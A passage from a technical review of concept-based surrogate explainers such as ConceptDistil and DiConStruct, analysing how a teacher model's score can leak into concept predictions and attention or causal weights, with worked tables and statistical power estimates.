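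Concept bottleneck models without a teacher show a similar effect when the output layer is too simple for the task. Parisini and colleagues gave models a linear output layer and trained them on true labels that depended non-linearly on the concepts. Even with the true concepts, such a layer reached 69%, 81% and 86% accuracy on three synthetic data sets, compared with 100% when the dependence was linear. In seven of nine comparisons, the models with the unsuitable layer leaked more, and a heavier concept loss generally did not compensate for this. ConceptDistil's weighted average is also a restrictive output layer, although its attention weights make it less rigid than a fixed linear one.

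### Keeping the gradient out

Bento and colleagues propose two remedies. Their "No gradient" version trains both networks at the same time but blocks the gradient where the concept predictions enter the weighted average, so the distillation loss updates only the attention network. Their "2-staged" version first trains the concept network to completion on the concept labels, then trains the attention network on its predictions. Koh and colleagues call this sequential training.

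Either remedy is enough to stop contamination. The attention network has its own layers and takes the payment data directly, so the distillation loss can reach the concept network only through the concept predictions. Once that route is closed, the concept network learns from the concept labels alone. It can still show the leakage that a concept-only model shows, but the excess leakage defined in the previous section should be 0 apart from chance. The two versions should also produce equally good concept predictions if they use the same settings and train for long enough.

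### The attention weights as a bypass

Neither remedy limits what the attention network can do. Take two payments with the same predictions for three concepts: 0.1 for "suspicious email", 0.3 for "suspicious items" and 0.9 for "suspicious device". The teacher gives one payment 0.70 and the other 0.20. The student can match both by changing nothing except the weights:

| Teacher's score | Weight on email (0.1) | Weight on items (0.3) | Weight on device (0.9) | Student's score |
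|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The concept predictions are identical in the two rows, so they cannot explain the difference between 0.70 and 0.20. The information behind that difference reached the output through the attention weights. This is a bypass, and no measure of leakage into the concept predictions would detect it.

However, it does affect the explanation. The device contributes 0.63 to the higher score and 0.045 to the lower one, so an analyst would naturally conclude that the teacher relied on the device in the first case and disregarded it in the second. That conclusion may be wrong, because the attention network has access to the whole payment and can estimate the teacher's score by itself, then produce any weights that average out to it. Many sets of weights give the same score. For example, 0.70 also results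 from weights of 0.25 on the email, 0 on the items and 0.75 on the device.

Interventions have the same problem. If the analyst finds the device harmless and corrects the concept prediction from 0.9 to 0, the higher score drops from 0.70 to 0.07 and the lower one from 0.20 to about 0.16. The attention weights do not change, because they depend on the payment data and not on the corrected concept. If the student learned those weights only because they helped it match the teacher's score, neither drop is evidence of how the teacher would treat a harmless device.

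If one concept prediction were always 1 and another always 0, the concepts would carry no information. The student's score would equal the weight on the first, and fidelity would depend only on how well the attention network imitated the teacher. With real predictions, the score can't go outside their range. For example, a weighted average of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 can't reach 0.97. If the teacher's score is 0.97, either the student's score will be wrong or a concept prediction has to change, and the gradient from the distillation loss can change concept predictions only in the unmodified version. Contamination and the bypass are therefore partly substitutes, because the better the attention network can match the teacher alone, the less the concept predictions need to change.

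In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated a similar bypass in methods that explain a prediction by picking out the input features that matter. These methods train a selector, which takes the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor, which must find the answer from those features alone. On handwritten digits, a method called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. One pixel's brightness is not enough to identify a digit, but the selector can classify the whole image and encode the answer in the position of the pixel it picks. Jethani and colleagues also proved that one feature is enough whenever the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

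Another of their proofs concerns features that determine which other features matter, such as troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. Heart imaging predicts the risk of death better if troponin is abnormal, but a chest x-ray may be better if it is normal. A selector can use troponin to choose between the two without listing it in the explanation. Similarly, ConceptDistil's attention network could use a detail of the payment that belongs to none of the six concepts to decide which concept gets the weight.

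The parallel is inexact because Jethani and colleagues studied feature selection without concepts or distillation. In L2X, a second network also has to learn what each selection stands for, whereas ConceptDistil's weights determine the score directly. Jethani and colleagues evaluate the selected features with a separate predictor trained on randomly chosen features, which therefore cannot have learned the selector's code. A similar control for ConceptDistil would replace the concept predictions with constants, the same for every payment, and retrain the attention network. Any fidelity it reached would come from the bypass alone. Bento and colleagues did not run such a control, so their fidelity figures do not show how much the concepts contribute.

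### The fraud experiment

Bento and colleagues used about 5.5 million payments to an online retailer, divided in sequence into 4.8 million for training, 200,000 for validation and 1 million for testing. They kept only the payments that the retailer's existing fraud system was least certain about, since these would most need explaining. This left 460,000 payments for training, 17,000 for validation and 107,000 for testing. Fraud makes up 2% of the full data but is much more common in this subset. Moreira and colleagues, who appear to have used the same sample, report a rate of 21.6%.

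The researchers used two teachers, a LightGBM model and a feedforward neural network. For each version of the student, they tried 50 combinations of settings, including λ, the learning rate, and the number and width of the layers, and reported the best result. They trained about 1,600 models in total. They measured fidelity on the uncertain test payments. They measured concept AUC, averaged over the six concepts, on 506 payments that fraud analysts had labelled by hand.

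Two baselines show how well a model performs when it is trained on only one of the tasks. The distillation baseline is an ordinary network that learns only the teacher's score. The concept baseline learns only the concepts. It is also the concept network in the two-stage version, so the two have the same AUC. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Fidelity, LightGBM teacher | Fidelity, neural network teacher | Concept AUC, LightGBM teacher | Concept AUC, neural network teacher |
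|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation baseline | 93.31 | 98.44 | – | – |
| Concept baseline | – | – | 78.12 | 78.12 |
| Default (joint training) | 91.43 | 97.10 | 76.43 | 77.16 |
| 2-staged | 88.07 | 94.73 | 78.12 | 78.12 |
| No gradient | 87.20 | 95.26 | 76.28 | 77.58 |

The paper's text and table disagree about which version loses the most fidelity. The text attributes the largest loss, about 6.1 points with the LightGBM teacher, to the two-stage version. In the table, the version with the blocked gradient has that loss (93.31 − 87.20 = 6.11), and the two-stage version is 5.24 points below the baseline. The table is probably right, because the text also describes the blocked version as worse than the two-stage version on both measures with this teacher.

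Fidelity is higher with the neural network teacher throughout. Bento and colleagues suggest that a student made of neural networks can imitate another neural network more easily than a collection of decision trees. Because the fidelity percentages are high, the differences between them look small. On a scale of 0 to 100, the default student's average error was 8.57 points with LightGBM and 2.90 with the neural network, while the two-stage student's was 11.93 and 5.27. Preventing distillation gradients from altering the concept predictions thus increased the error by about 40% with LightGBM and 80% with the neural network.

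Bento and colleagues interpret the results as confirming a trade-off between fidelity and explanation quality, since each baseline beats the jointly trained students at its own task. They also trained about 400 more models with the LightGBM teacher, varying λ from 0 to 1. Models with λ near 1 tended to have the highest fidelity, while most of those with a concept AUC above 70% had λ near 0. Most models on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures, had λ around 0.5.

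We can learn little about contamination from the ends of this range. Concept AUC must fall at λ = 1 because training doesn't use the concept labels, and fidelity must fall at λ = 0 because nothing trains the attention network. Between these ends, the researchers drew all the other settings at random along with λ, so the results do not isolate the effect of λ on an otherwise identical student.

### Does contamination explain the lower concept AUC?

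With the LightGBM teacher, blocking the distillation gradient did not restore the student's concept AUC. The default student is 1.69 points below the concept baseline, and the student with the blocked gradient is 1.84 points below it. Contamination cannot explain the second gap, because no distillation gradient reaches that student's concept network. Something other than contamination could therefore explain the default student's gap too.

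The results with the neural network teacher support the hypothesis a little more strongly. The default student is 0.96 points below the baseline and the blocked version is 0.54 points below it, so contamination might be responsible for the 0.42-point difference.

With the gradient blocked, the concept network trains on the same payments and concept labels whichever teacher the student imitates, so its concept AUC should not depend on the teacher. But it was 76.28 with one teacher and 77.58 with the other. This 1.30-point difference must come from random variation or the choice of settings, and it is larger than the whole 0.96-point gap that contamination is supposed to explain for the neural network teacher. The search for settings is a plausible cause, because the researchers chose the concept baseline purely for its concept predictions, whereas a search for the best student presumably also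 had to consider fidelity, and the settings that suit one task may not suit the other.

The small test set adds further uncertainty. The published figures allow a rough estimate with the Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation for the standard error (SE) of an AUC of A, given n₁ cases with the concept and n₂ without it:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Analysts found a suspicious device in 11.7% of the payments they labelled. At that rate, about 59 of the 506 would have one, and the standard error for an AUC of 0.78 would be 3.7 points. For good customer history, the most common concept, with about 124 cases, it is 2.6 points. The average over all six concepts has a standard error of about 1.3 points if their errors are independent, and up to 3.1 if they are correlated. Even with a standard error of 1.3 points,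 the 95% interval for the concept baseline is roughly 75.6 to 80.6, which includes every other concept AUC in the table.

That interval overstates the uncertainty about differences, because all the models were tested on the same 506 payments. An unusually hard sample lowers every model's AUC, and the shared part of the error cancels out when one is subtracted from another. How much cancels depends on the correlation r between the errors of the two models:

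SE of the difference = 1.3 × √(2(1 − r))

The standard error of a difference is 1.3 points at r = 0.5, 0.8 points at r = 0.8, and 0.6 points at r = 0.9. The default student's 1.69-point gap with LightGBM would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if r were above about 0.77, and its 0.96-point gap with the neural network teacher only if r were above about 0.93. Correlations this high are possible for similar models trained on the same data, but checking would require the individual predictions, and the paper reports only averages. These thresholds also treat the six concepts as independent and ignore the variation between training runs, so the true thresholds are probably higher.

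Detecting a difference of 0.96 points would require a larger test set, with about 1,400 labelled payments if r is 0.8 or about 3,400 if r is 0.5. Analysts labelled 2,643 payments in all, but most of those were used to produce the concept labels for training.

The loss of fidelity is much better established. With 107,000 test payments, sampling error in fidelity is no more than about 0.1 points. The two protected versions should perform alike but differ by 0.87 points with one teacher and 0.53 with the other, which gives an idea of how much the search for settings affects fidelity. The default student has higher fidelity than the protected versions, by 3.4 and 4.2 points with LightGBM and by 2.4 and 1.8 points with the neural network. Letting the gradient through almost certainly changed the concept predictions in a way that helped the student match the teacher.

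That change may be poor calibration rather than leakage. Suppose the concept network rarely gives any concept more than 0.6, and joint training stretches its predictions so that every 0.6 becomes 0.9. Fidelity improves because the student can reach higher scores. But the payments stay in the same order, so concept AUC does not change, and the stretched predictions carry exactly as much information about the teacher as before. They are poorly calibrated because a prediction of 0.9 no longer corresponds to a 90% chance that the concept is present.

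Leakage can also be severe without lowering AUC, as it was in the matched pairs of models that Parisini and colleagues compared. A small drop in ConceptDistil's AUC is therefore weak evidence for or against leakage. Applying the conditional measure from the previous section to the default student and the concept baseline would distinguish stretched predictions from leaky ones. Bento and colleagues did not measure leakage in this sense, and their data are private.

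### Later experiments

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this three-way comparison with any teacher. The most relevant recent systems each use one arrangement without comparing it with the others.

Tapli and colleagues use only the two-stage arrangement, so contamination cannot explain their accuracy gains on either ImageNet or Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. On Places365, the teacher raised accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, a smaller gain than on ImageNet. The results show that a teacher can help a student somewhat even when it cannot alter the student's concepts, but they do not show how much more accuracy joint training would have added or how much damage it would have done.

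In AnyBottle, the distillation gradient can reach the concepts at an earlier stage, before anyone has named them. Stammer and colleagues obtain their pool of patterns from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks image features down into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the features from them. They optionally tune the autoencoder so that the teacher gives nearly the same output for the reconstructed features as for the originals, and they report that this can make the patterns more suitable for the task and reduce the number needed. The tuning also changes what the patterns respond to. There are no concept labels to compare the patterns with, so contamination in Bento and colleagues' sense has no baseline here, and a person checking the names afterwards would be judging patterns that the teacher has already influenced.

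DiConStruct, which Moreira and colleagues developed at the same company as ConceptDistil, again uses joint training. Its loss combines the distillation loss, a weighted concept loss, and a term that encourages independence between the variables from which the student computes its concepts. Moreira and colleagues compare versions with and without the independence term, but the distillation loss trains every part of the explainer in all of them.

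## The teacher's score as an input to the explanation

ConceptDistil's attention network has to learn to imitate the teacher because it receives only the payment when in use. DiConStruct, which Moreira and colleagues published two years later, has a version that avoids this step by taking the teacher's score for the payment as an input and using it to decide how much each concept counts. A surrogate explainer runs alongside the teacher, so the score is already available when the explanation begins.

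### From a payment to a causal graph

DiConStruct's explanations show how concepts affect one another and the score. They take the form of a structural causal model, which consists of variables, a loop-free graph with arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable. Each concept also has an exogenous variable, a number that stands for all influences on the concept from outside the graph.

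A neural network computes the exogenous variables from the payment. It has the same layout as ConceptDistil's concept network, but each branch ends in an exogenous variable u, also between 0 and 1, instead of a concept prediction. The graph then turns these numbers into concept predictions. For concept k:

ĉₖ = σ(bₖ + logit(uₖ) + Σ mⱼₖ)

Here logit(u) is ln[u / (1 − u)], and σ converts a logit back to a value between 0 and 1. The constant bₖ comes from training. The sum adds a contribution mⱼₖ for each concept j that has an arrow to k, so a concept without incoming arrows depends only on its own u. The student's score has the same kind of equation, without the u term:

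s = σ(b + Σ mⱼ)

The graph is an input to the method, and can be drawn by experts or inferred from data by an algorithm. Moreira and colleagues tried three such algorithms (PC, ICA-LiNGAM and NO TEARS) and a "trivial" graph, in which every concept points only to the score. They allowed no arrows out of the score in any graph, on the grounds that a teacher's score never causes a concept.

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

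L = distillation loss + β × concept loss + γ × independence loss

The first two loss terms are binary cross-entropies, as in ConceptDistil. The third penalises dependence between the exogenous variables, and its gradient affects only the network that produces them. The distillation gradient reaches every part of the explainer, so it can contaminate the concept predictions here too.

To measure how much a concept matters for a payment, the explainer sets the concept to present or absent, removes the arrows into it, keeps the exogenous variables as they were and recomputes the score. The change in the score is the concept's attribution. A prediction of exactly 0 or 1 would have an infinite logit, so "absent" and "present" stand for the 5th and 95th percentiles of that concept's predictions in training. Moreira and colleagues call the result a total effect, but they also describe holding the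 other concept predictions fixed, which would leave out any effect that passes through another concept.

In the published example of a fraud explanation, "suspicious device" has the largest attribution. The absence of good customer history also raises the predictions for the suspicious concepts it points to.

### Fixed and score-dependent weights

DiConStruct has two variants, which differ in how they compute the contributions m. In the global variant, each arrow has one weight for all payments:

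mⱼₖ = wⱼₖ · logit(ĉⱼ)

In the local variant, the weight is the output of a small neural network that receives all the exogenous variables and the teacher's score t:

mⱼₖ = Wⱼₖ(u, t) · logit(ĉⱼ)

Moreira and colleagues added t to improve fidelity. Inserting the local contribution into the equation for a concept gives

ĉₖ = σ(bₖ + logit(uₖ) + Σ Wⱼₖ(u, t) · logit(ĉⱼ))

The teacher's score t is now part of the formula for predicting every concept that has an arrow from another concept. The local variant therefore breaks the rule that the score never causes a concept, although the graph shows no arrow from the score to any concept. In the trivial graph, the sum is empty and t enters only the equation for the student's score.

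Suppose the graph has an arrow from "good customer history" to "suspicious device". Two payments have the same prediction for good history, 0.2, and the same exogenous variable for the device, 0.7, and the constant is 0. The teacher scores the first payment at 0.9 and the second at 0.3. If the weight is −0.5 for the first payment and 0.25 for the second, the device predictions are 0.82 and 0.62. An analyst would think the first device is more suspicious, but the difference comes only from the weight, which depends on the teacher's score.

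Blocking the distillation gradient, which protected the concept predictions in ConceptDistil, would not prevent this leakage. The concept loss also trains the weights between concepts, and a suspicious device is more than twice as common in fraudulent payments as in legitimate ones. Raising the device prediction whenever the teacher's score is high can therefore lower the concept loss. The predictions might even become more accurate, but the explanation would be circular, because the analyst would read the device as a reason for the teacher's score when the score was part of the evidence for the device.

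The weights also take every exogenous variable as input, regardless of which arrows the graph contains, so a concept with no arrow to the score can still influence it by changing the weight on another concept's arrow.

### A weight that can reproduce any score

Take a local explainer with one concept, "suspicious device", and a constant of 0. It can match the teacher perfectly if the weight function learns

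W(t) = logit(t) / logit(ĉ)

Nobody has reported this solution in a trained explainer, but the equations allow it. The table shows the result for two payments that both have a device prediction of 0.8. In the last two columns, "absent" means a prediction of 0.1 and "present" means 0.9.

| Teacher's score | Weight | Student's score | Score if device absent | Score if device present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
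| 0.30 | −0.61 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 1.58 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A suspicious device appears to be evidence against fraud for the first payment and strong evidence of fraud for the second, although nothing about the device differs. The sign of the weight depends only on whether the teacher's score is below or above 0.5.

The solution works for any device prediction except exactly 0.5, which has a logit of 0. It would even work if the prediction were 0.8 for every payment and so carried no information.

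As in ConceptDistil, an intervention doesn't reveal the problem, because the weight stays the same. The published bar chart of attributions also hides the change of sign, because it sums the absolute values of the two effects. The bars would be 0.59 and 0.94 long, so the device would appear to matter a great deal in both cases, and only the colour of the arrow in the graph would differ.

Giving the explainer the teacher's score as an input creates a bypass through the weights, like the one in ConceptDistil, except that the explainer does not have to learn how the teacher works. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts side channels in a model's label predictor as a source of leakage.

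Under the formal criterion in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), a feature selection method leaks the label if knowing which method made the selection changes the label's probability. This criterion can be adapted to DiConStruct, whose weights leak if they give information about the teacher's score that the concept predictions do not. In the table, the device prediction is the same for both payments, but the weight identifies the score exactly.

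Many explanation methods use the answer they are explaining. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (*Don't be fooled*, 2023) studied methods that score input features for a chosen class, such as SHAP and LIME. They proved that if the chosen class is the true label, the selected features can predict the label better than the complete input. This cannot happen on average if the class is the model's own prediction, because the model computed that prediction from the same input. But the explanation can still make the predicted class look more likely than it is. In their example, a model gives a patient a 52% risk of death, and a clinician who reads only the highlighted parts of the notes may miss evidence that the patient will survive.

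The local variant resembles the second case, because the teacher computes its score from the payment. The score adds no information about whether the payment is fraudulent to what the explainer already has, but it can make the concepts appear to support the teacher's decision more strongly than they do.

One reasonable argument for giving the explainer the teacher's score is that it can prevent mismatches like the one for payment C in the first section, where the analyst read an explanation of the wrong decision. However, SHAP and LIME remove features and measure how the model's output changes, whereas DiConStruct learns only from the scores the teacher gave to unaltered payments. A matching score is therefore no evidence that changing a concept would affect the teacher's score as the explainer predicts.

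### Higher fidelity than a pure imitator

Moreira and colleagues tested DiConStruct on the same kind of fraud data as ConceptDistil and on photographs of birds. The bird teacher classifies each photograph as showing a warbler or not, and 12.6% of them do. The students use seven concepts, such as a black eye or a bill shorter than the head. The researchers selected these from 28 candidates because they were the most strongly related to the teacher's score.

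They trained 50 explainers with random settings for each combination of variant, graph and teacher, 2,400 in total. They then repeatedly drew 20 explainers from each set of 50 and kept the one with the highest sum of fidelity and concept accuracy on validation data. The table gives the average test results in percent for the neural network teachers.

| Model | Fidelity, birds | Concept accuracy, birds | Fidelity, fraud | Concept accuracy, fraud |
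|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 96.33 | – | 97.86 | – |
| Concepts only | – | 76.07 | – | 82.25 |
| Distilled CBM | 93.90 | 75.52 | 96.19 | 82.57 |
| Global | 94.30 | 75.44 | 96.62 | 82.58 |
| Global, with independence loss | 93.83 | 75.43 | 96.45 | 82.55 |
| Local | 98.79 | 75.11 | 99.27 | 82.45 |
| Local, with independence loss | 98.83 | 74.89 | 99.23 | 82.42 |

The distilled CBM is the surrogate CBM from the first section. It has no causal graph and does not take the teacher's score as input at inference. Adding a graph with fixed weights improves fidelity by about 0.4 points, which is similar to the variation between searches.

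The local variant is more faithful to the teacher than the imitator, a network trained only to predict the teacher's score. Its average error is 1.21 points on the bird data, compared with 3.67 for the imitator, and 0.73 on the fraud data, compared with 2.14. Adding a concept task to an ordinary student would probably not cut the error by two thirds. Moreira and colleagues attribute the improvement to the teacher's score, which the local variant receives as an input and the imitator does not.

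The results for the LightGBM fraud teacher support this explanation. As in the ConceptDistil experiment, fidelity is lower with this teacher for the imitator (90.75%) and for the global variant without the independence loss (about 92%). The local variant still reaches 99.4% or more with every graph. This teacher should be harder to match for a student that has to learn how it works, but not for one that receives its score.

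Only some local explainers received the teacher's score, because the search varied this setting. In the plots of individual explainers, the ones that received it form a separate cluster with high fidelity. Weights that vary from payment to payment are therefore not enough to produce the improvement. The local explainers in the table almost certainly received the score, because the selection favored fidelity.

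The improvement doesn't require the causal arrows between concepts either. With the trivial graph and no independence loss, local fidelity is 98.58% on the birds and 99.37% on fraud, about the same as with the other graphs. The score can therefore produce nearly all the improvement through the weights on the arrows into the output, without changing the concept predictions. This suggests that the distillation loss puts little pressure on the weights between concepts, but those weights could still depend on the score in trained explainers.

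### Attributions that change direction

Some published figures indicate that concepts change direction in trained local explainers. Moreira and colleagues measured the variance of each concept's attributions across payments and averaged it over the concepts. On the fraud data, the average variance for the effect of setting a concept to "present" is 0.33 in the local variant and 0.06 in the global variant.

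If setting a concept to present always moved the score in the same direction, all its attributions would lie between 0 and 1, or all between −1 and 0. The variance of numbers within a range of length 1 is at most 0.25. An average variance of 0.33 therefore means that at least one concept raises the fraud score for some payments and lowers it for others. One harmless cause is that up to 5% of payments have a concept prediction above the value that stands for "present", so setting the concept to present lowers it. These payments alone could produce such a high variance only if their scores changed by nearly the whole scale.

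Moreira and colleagues treat high variance as a strength, because an explainer that gives nearly the same attributions for every payment hardly explains individual decisions. Some changes of direction may also be real, since high-speed ordering might be suspicious for a new customer but normal for a business that reorders supplies. But the solution in the earlier table would also produce high variance, and the measure can't separate that from real differences between payments. Comparing local explainers with and without the score would help, but the published averages don't separate the two groups.

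### What concept accuracy misses

The local variant loses at most about half a point of concept accuracy compared with the corresponding global variant. This is weak evidence that the concept predictions are intact, because the measure rounds every prediction at 0.5.

Rounding hides much of the teacher's influence when concepts are rare, as they are in the fraud data. Most predictions for a suspicious device should be well below 0.5. If the teacher's score moves a prediction from 0.05 to 0.45, the rounded answer is "absent" both times. But the graph uses logits, and the logit rises from −2.94 to −0.20. With a fixed weight of 2 on the arrow to the output, this adds 5.5 to the output's logit, enough to move the student's score from 0.06 to 0.94.

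Concept accuracy also has little room to vary on the fraud data. On average, each concept is present in 18.3% of the payments that analysts labelled, so a student that always answered "absent" would be about 81.7% accurate. Every model in the table is within one percentage point of that. The most and least accurate models differ by 0.33 points, or about 10 of the 3,036 answers (six concepts for each of 506 test payments).

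Concept accuracy is more informative for the birds. The models reach 75% or 76%, while always giving the more common answer for each concept would reach about 66%. The local variant is about a point less accurate than the concept-only model. Receiving the teacher's score could be the cause, but the global variant and the distilled CBM are also less accurate than the concept-only model, and they don't receive the score.

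### The independence loss

Moreira and colleagues require the exogenous variables to be independent because dependence between them would suggest that the graph is missing a common cause. For example, if suspicious emails and suspicious deliveries tend to occur together, an arrow between the two concepts should account for it.

To enforce this, they train a second network, the discriminator. It receives some real combinations of exogenous variables and some artificial ones, which the researchers create by shuffling each variable separately among the payments in a batch. Shuffling preserves the values of each variable but breaks any link between them. The discriminator outputs the probability D that a combination is real, and the independence loss is the average over real combinations of

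ln[D / (1 − D)]

If the variables are independent, the discriminator can't tell the two kinds of combinations apart, so D is 0.5 and the loss is 0. If the discriminator gives real combinations a probability of 0.8, the loss is 1.39. Training changes the exogenous variables to reduce this loss while the discriminator keeps learning.

The loss can discourage the teacher's score from leaking into several exogenous variables at once. If the variables for email, delivery and device all encoded the score, they would depend on one another, and the loss would penalise that dependence. But a single variable could encode the whole score without a penalty if it remained independent of the others. The loss also does not prevent the local weights from using the score, because the explainer applies those weights after computing the exogenous variables.

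In the main results, adding the independence loss changes fidelity by less than half a point and concept accuracy by less than a quarter of a point. Some of the bird comparisons also involve different graphs, because Moreira and colleagues chose the best graph for each variant separately. The small changes don't show whether the loss achieved its purpose, since they don't report how independent the exogenous variables became.

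The trivial graph gives some reason for doubt. It has no arrows between concepts, so independent exogenous variables produce independent concept predictions. But all five suspicious concepts are more common in fraud than in legitimate payments, so they probably tend to occur together, and forcing their predictions to be independent should reduce accuracy. In the global variant with this graph, however, concept accuracy on the fraud data was 82.53% with the independence loss and 82.43% without it. Either the loss had little influence in the selected explainers, or accuracy was too insensitive a measure to show its effect.

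### Does the causal structure reduce leakage?

Moreira and colleagues discuss leakage among the limitations of their method, DiConStruct. They expect leakage to be "somewhat mitigated" because DiConStruct predicts the score through a structural causal model. They did not measure it, and they suggest that future work measure it and test a version with hard concepts.

Their argument is most plausible for the global variant. Its weights are the same for every payment, so they can't carry information about a particular score, and a concept without an arrow to the output can affect it only through other concepts. But these restrictions can also make the concept predictions more likely to leak information about the score. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in most of their models when the output layer was too simple for the task (see the previous section).

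The same researchers compared models that pass on concept probabilities with models that pass on logits, as DiConStruct does. Giving more weight to the concept loss reduced leakage less in the logit models, and the lowest level they reached was significantly higher. This may be because logits can vary widely while the probability stays near 0 or 1. If a concept is present, raising its predicted probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers the concept loss by only 0.01 but doubles the logit from 4.6 to 9.2. These models learned from true labels, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a teacher.

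In the local variant, the graph is a much weaker restriction. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) uses a similar design, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes and a neural network sets the weights for each input. It proves that this model can approximate any function, whatever its causal graph. The model learns from true labels and doesn't receive a teacher's score, but its weights depend on the input, which is enough to remove the limits of a fixed linear equation. The proof doesn't apply directly to DiConStruct, whose weights depend only on the exogenous variables and the score, but it shows that a causal graph alone does not limit what a model can compute.

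De Felice and colleagues also criticise DiConStruct because its output may not match the teacher's and because it infers causal structure from observational data alone. The local variant largely addresses the first criticism, but does so by using the teacher's score as an input.

No published study appears to have measured leakage in DiConStruct. When Moreira and colleagues presented the method at Imperial College London in June 2024, their list of limitations covered the completeness of the concepts, tasks with more than two classes, and learning the graph, but not leakage.

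*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that closes the bypass through the weights. It adds a concept layer and a new output layer to a frozen network. The output layer receives only the concept representations, so no information can reach it by another path. Training also penalises the model if replacing the representation of an absent concept changes the output, and the researchers measure how much each concept contributes. Leakage is still possible because each concept is a vector whose length shows whether the concept is present but whose direction is free to express context. The system learns from expert outputs or true labels, and the experiments did not include DiConStruct.

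In the earlier table, the device has a large effect on the student's score, so measuring a concept's effect inside the explainer would not detect that solution. A more direct test would keep the payment the same and change only the teacher's score given to the explainer. Any change in the concept predictions would then come from that score. If the concept predictions stayed the same but the student's score still followed the altered teacher's score, the match would come from the weights.

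This test needs no concept labels, and the code and bird photographs are public. Small changes to the score would give the most reliable results. In training, each payment appears only with its own score, so the explainer's response to a very different score may reflect only the absence of such combinations from the training data.

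## Matching the teacher through a fixed concept layer

In ConceptDistil and DiConStruct, the teacher's score influences the explanation through a gradient, flexible weights or an extra input. A simpler student can omit all three. Its concept predictor learns only from concept labels and is then frozen, and its output layer has one fixed weight per concept. It can still reproduce teacher decisions that have little to do with its concepts, because soft concept scores contain a lot of information about the input that the concepts' names don't describe.

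### Odd and even digits

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage can occur even in sequential training, where the concept network is frozen before the second network is trained. Sequential training had seemed to prevent leakage, because Margeloiu and colleagues had found no sign of it in their sequential models. The experiment used true labels, without a teacher, and images of handwritten digits, half of them odd and half even, with every 4 and 5 left out. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained one network to predict two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", and froze it. They then trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. Both concepts were absent from every image, so the true concepts were useless for this task and accuracy should have been 50%, but the second network reached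 69%.

The first network was trained only with the label "absent", but its scores differed between images. A score depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4", so it carries some information about the image's position relative to the others. Mahinpei and colleagues compared the scores with the first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most, and found correlations of −0.72 for "is 4" and −0.67 for "is 5". That direction happens to separate odd digits from even ones quite well, and a classifier given only an image's position along it was 86% accurate.

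Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the experiment ten times, with a simple classifier that copies the majority label of the three most similar training examples. Average accuracy was 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with rounded ones. (They give the missing digits as 3 and 4.)

They also constructed a simpler case that shows the mechanism. Points in a plane form four clusters. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters, and the label is unrelated to the concept. The simplest suitable concept predictor applies the logistic function to the vertical coordinate, which gives these scores at the cluster centres:

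| Cluster centre | Concept | Label | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and the four scores together identify the label. The four-score student used earlier to illustrate the leakage formula shows the same pattern, but here the predictor was trained without the label. With trained networks, Lockhart and colleagues predicted the label correctly for 85.6% of points from soft scores and 49.5% from rounded scores. In a version where the concept was absent from every point, as in the digit experiment, accuracy from soft scores was 98.1%.

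The same should happen with a teacher. If the teacher recognises odd digits almost perfectly, its predictions nearly match the true labels, so the output layer can learn to predict them from the same scores. The output layer can use this leakage even though none of it counts as excess.

Adding concepts makes this easier. Mahinpei and colleagues also defined meaningless concepts by dividing the space of images with random planes. The more of these concepts they used, the more soft scores outperformed rounded ones.

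### Two linear layers make one

Concept models for images now often have hundreds or thousands of concepts. Many of them compute the concept scores with a single linear layer on top of a frozen vision network, and the class scores with another. If a stands for the network's features, W_c for the weights of the concept layer and W_f for those of the output layer, the result is

W_f (W_c a) = (W_f W_c) a = W a

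The two layers multiply into one, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier on the features. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. It affects several well-known designs, including Label-free CBM, and training the layers one after the other does not prevent it.

Suppose the teacher is a linear classifier on the same features, with weights W_t. The student matches it exactly if W_f W_c = W_t. If the concept scores determine the features, some output layer W_f always satisfies this equation, whatever the concepts mean. The scores determine the features when W_c has as many linearly independent rows, one per concept, as there are features.

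In March 2026, Tapli and colleagues demonstrated the problem with CBM-Suite on ImageNet100, a 100-class photo collection. A vision-language model scores how well each image matches the text of each concept, and the student's concept layer learns to reproduce these scores. The researchers replaced the relevant concepts, which a language model had generated from the class names, with either 2,500 random strings such as "yeoxs" or words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". Linear students were still more than 85% accurate with either list.

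Even the scores for a random string carry information about an image. The vision-language model converts the string into a direction in the space it uses for images, and the score measures how closely the image matches that direction. A few thousand such scores describe the image in detail, whatever the strings are.

### Recovering a teacher from random scores

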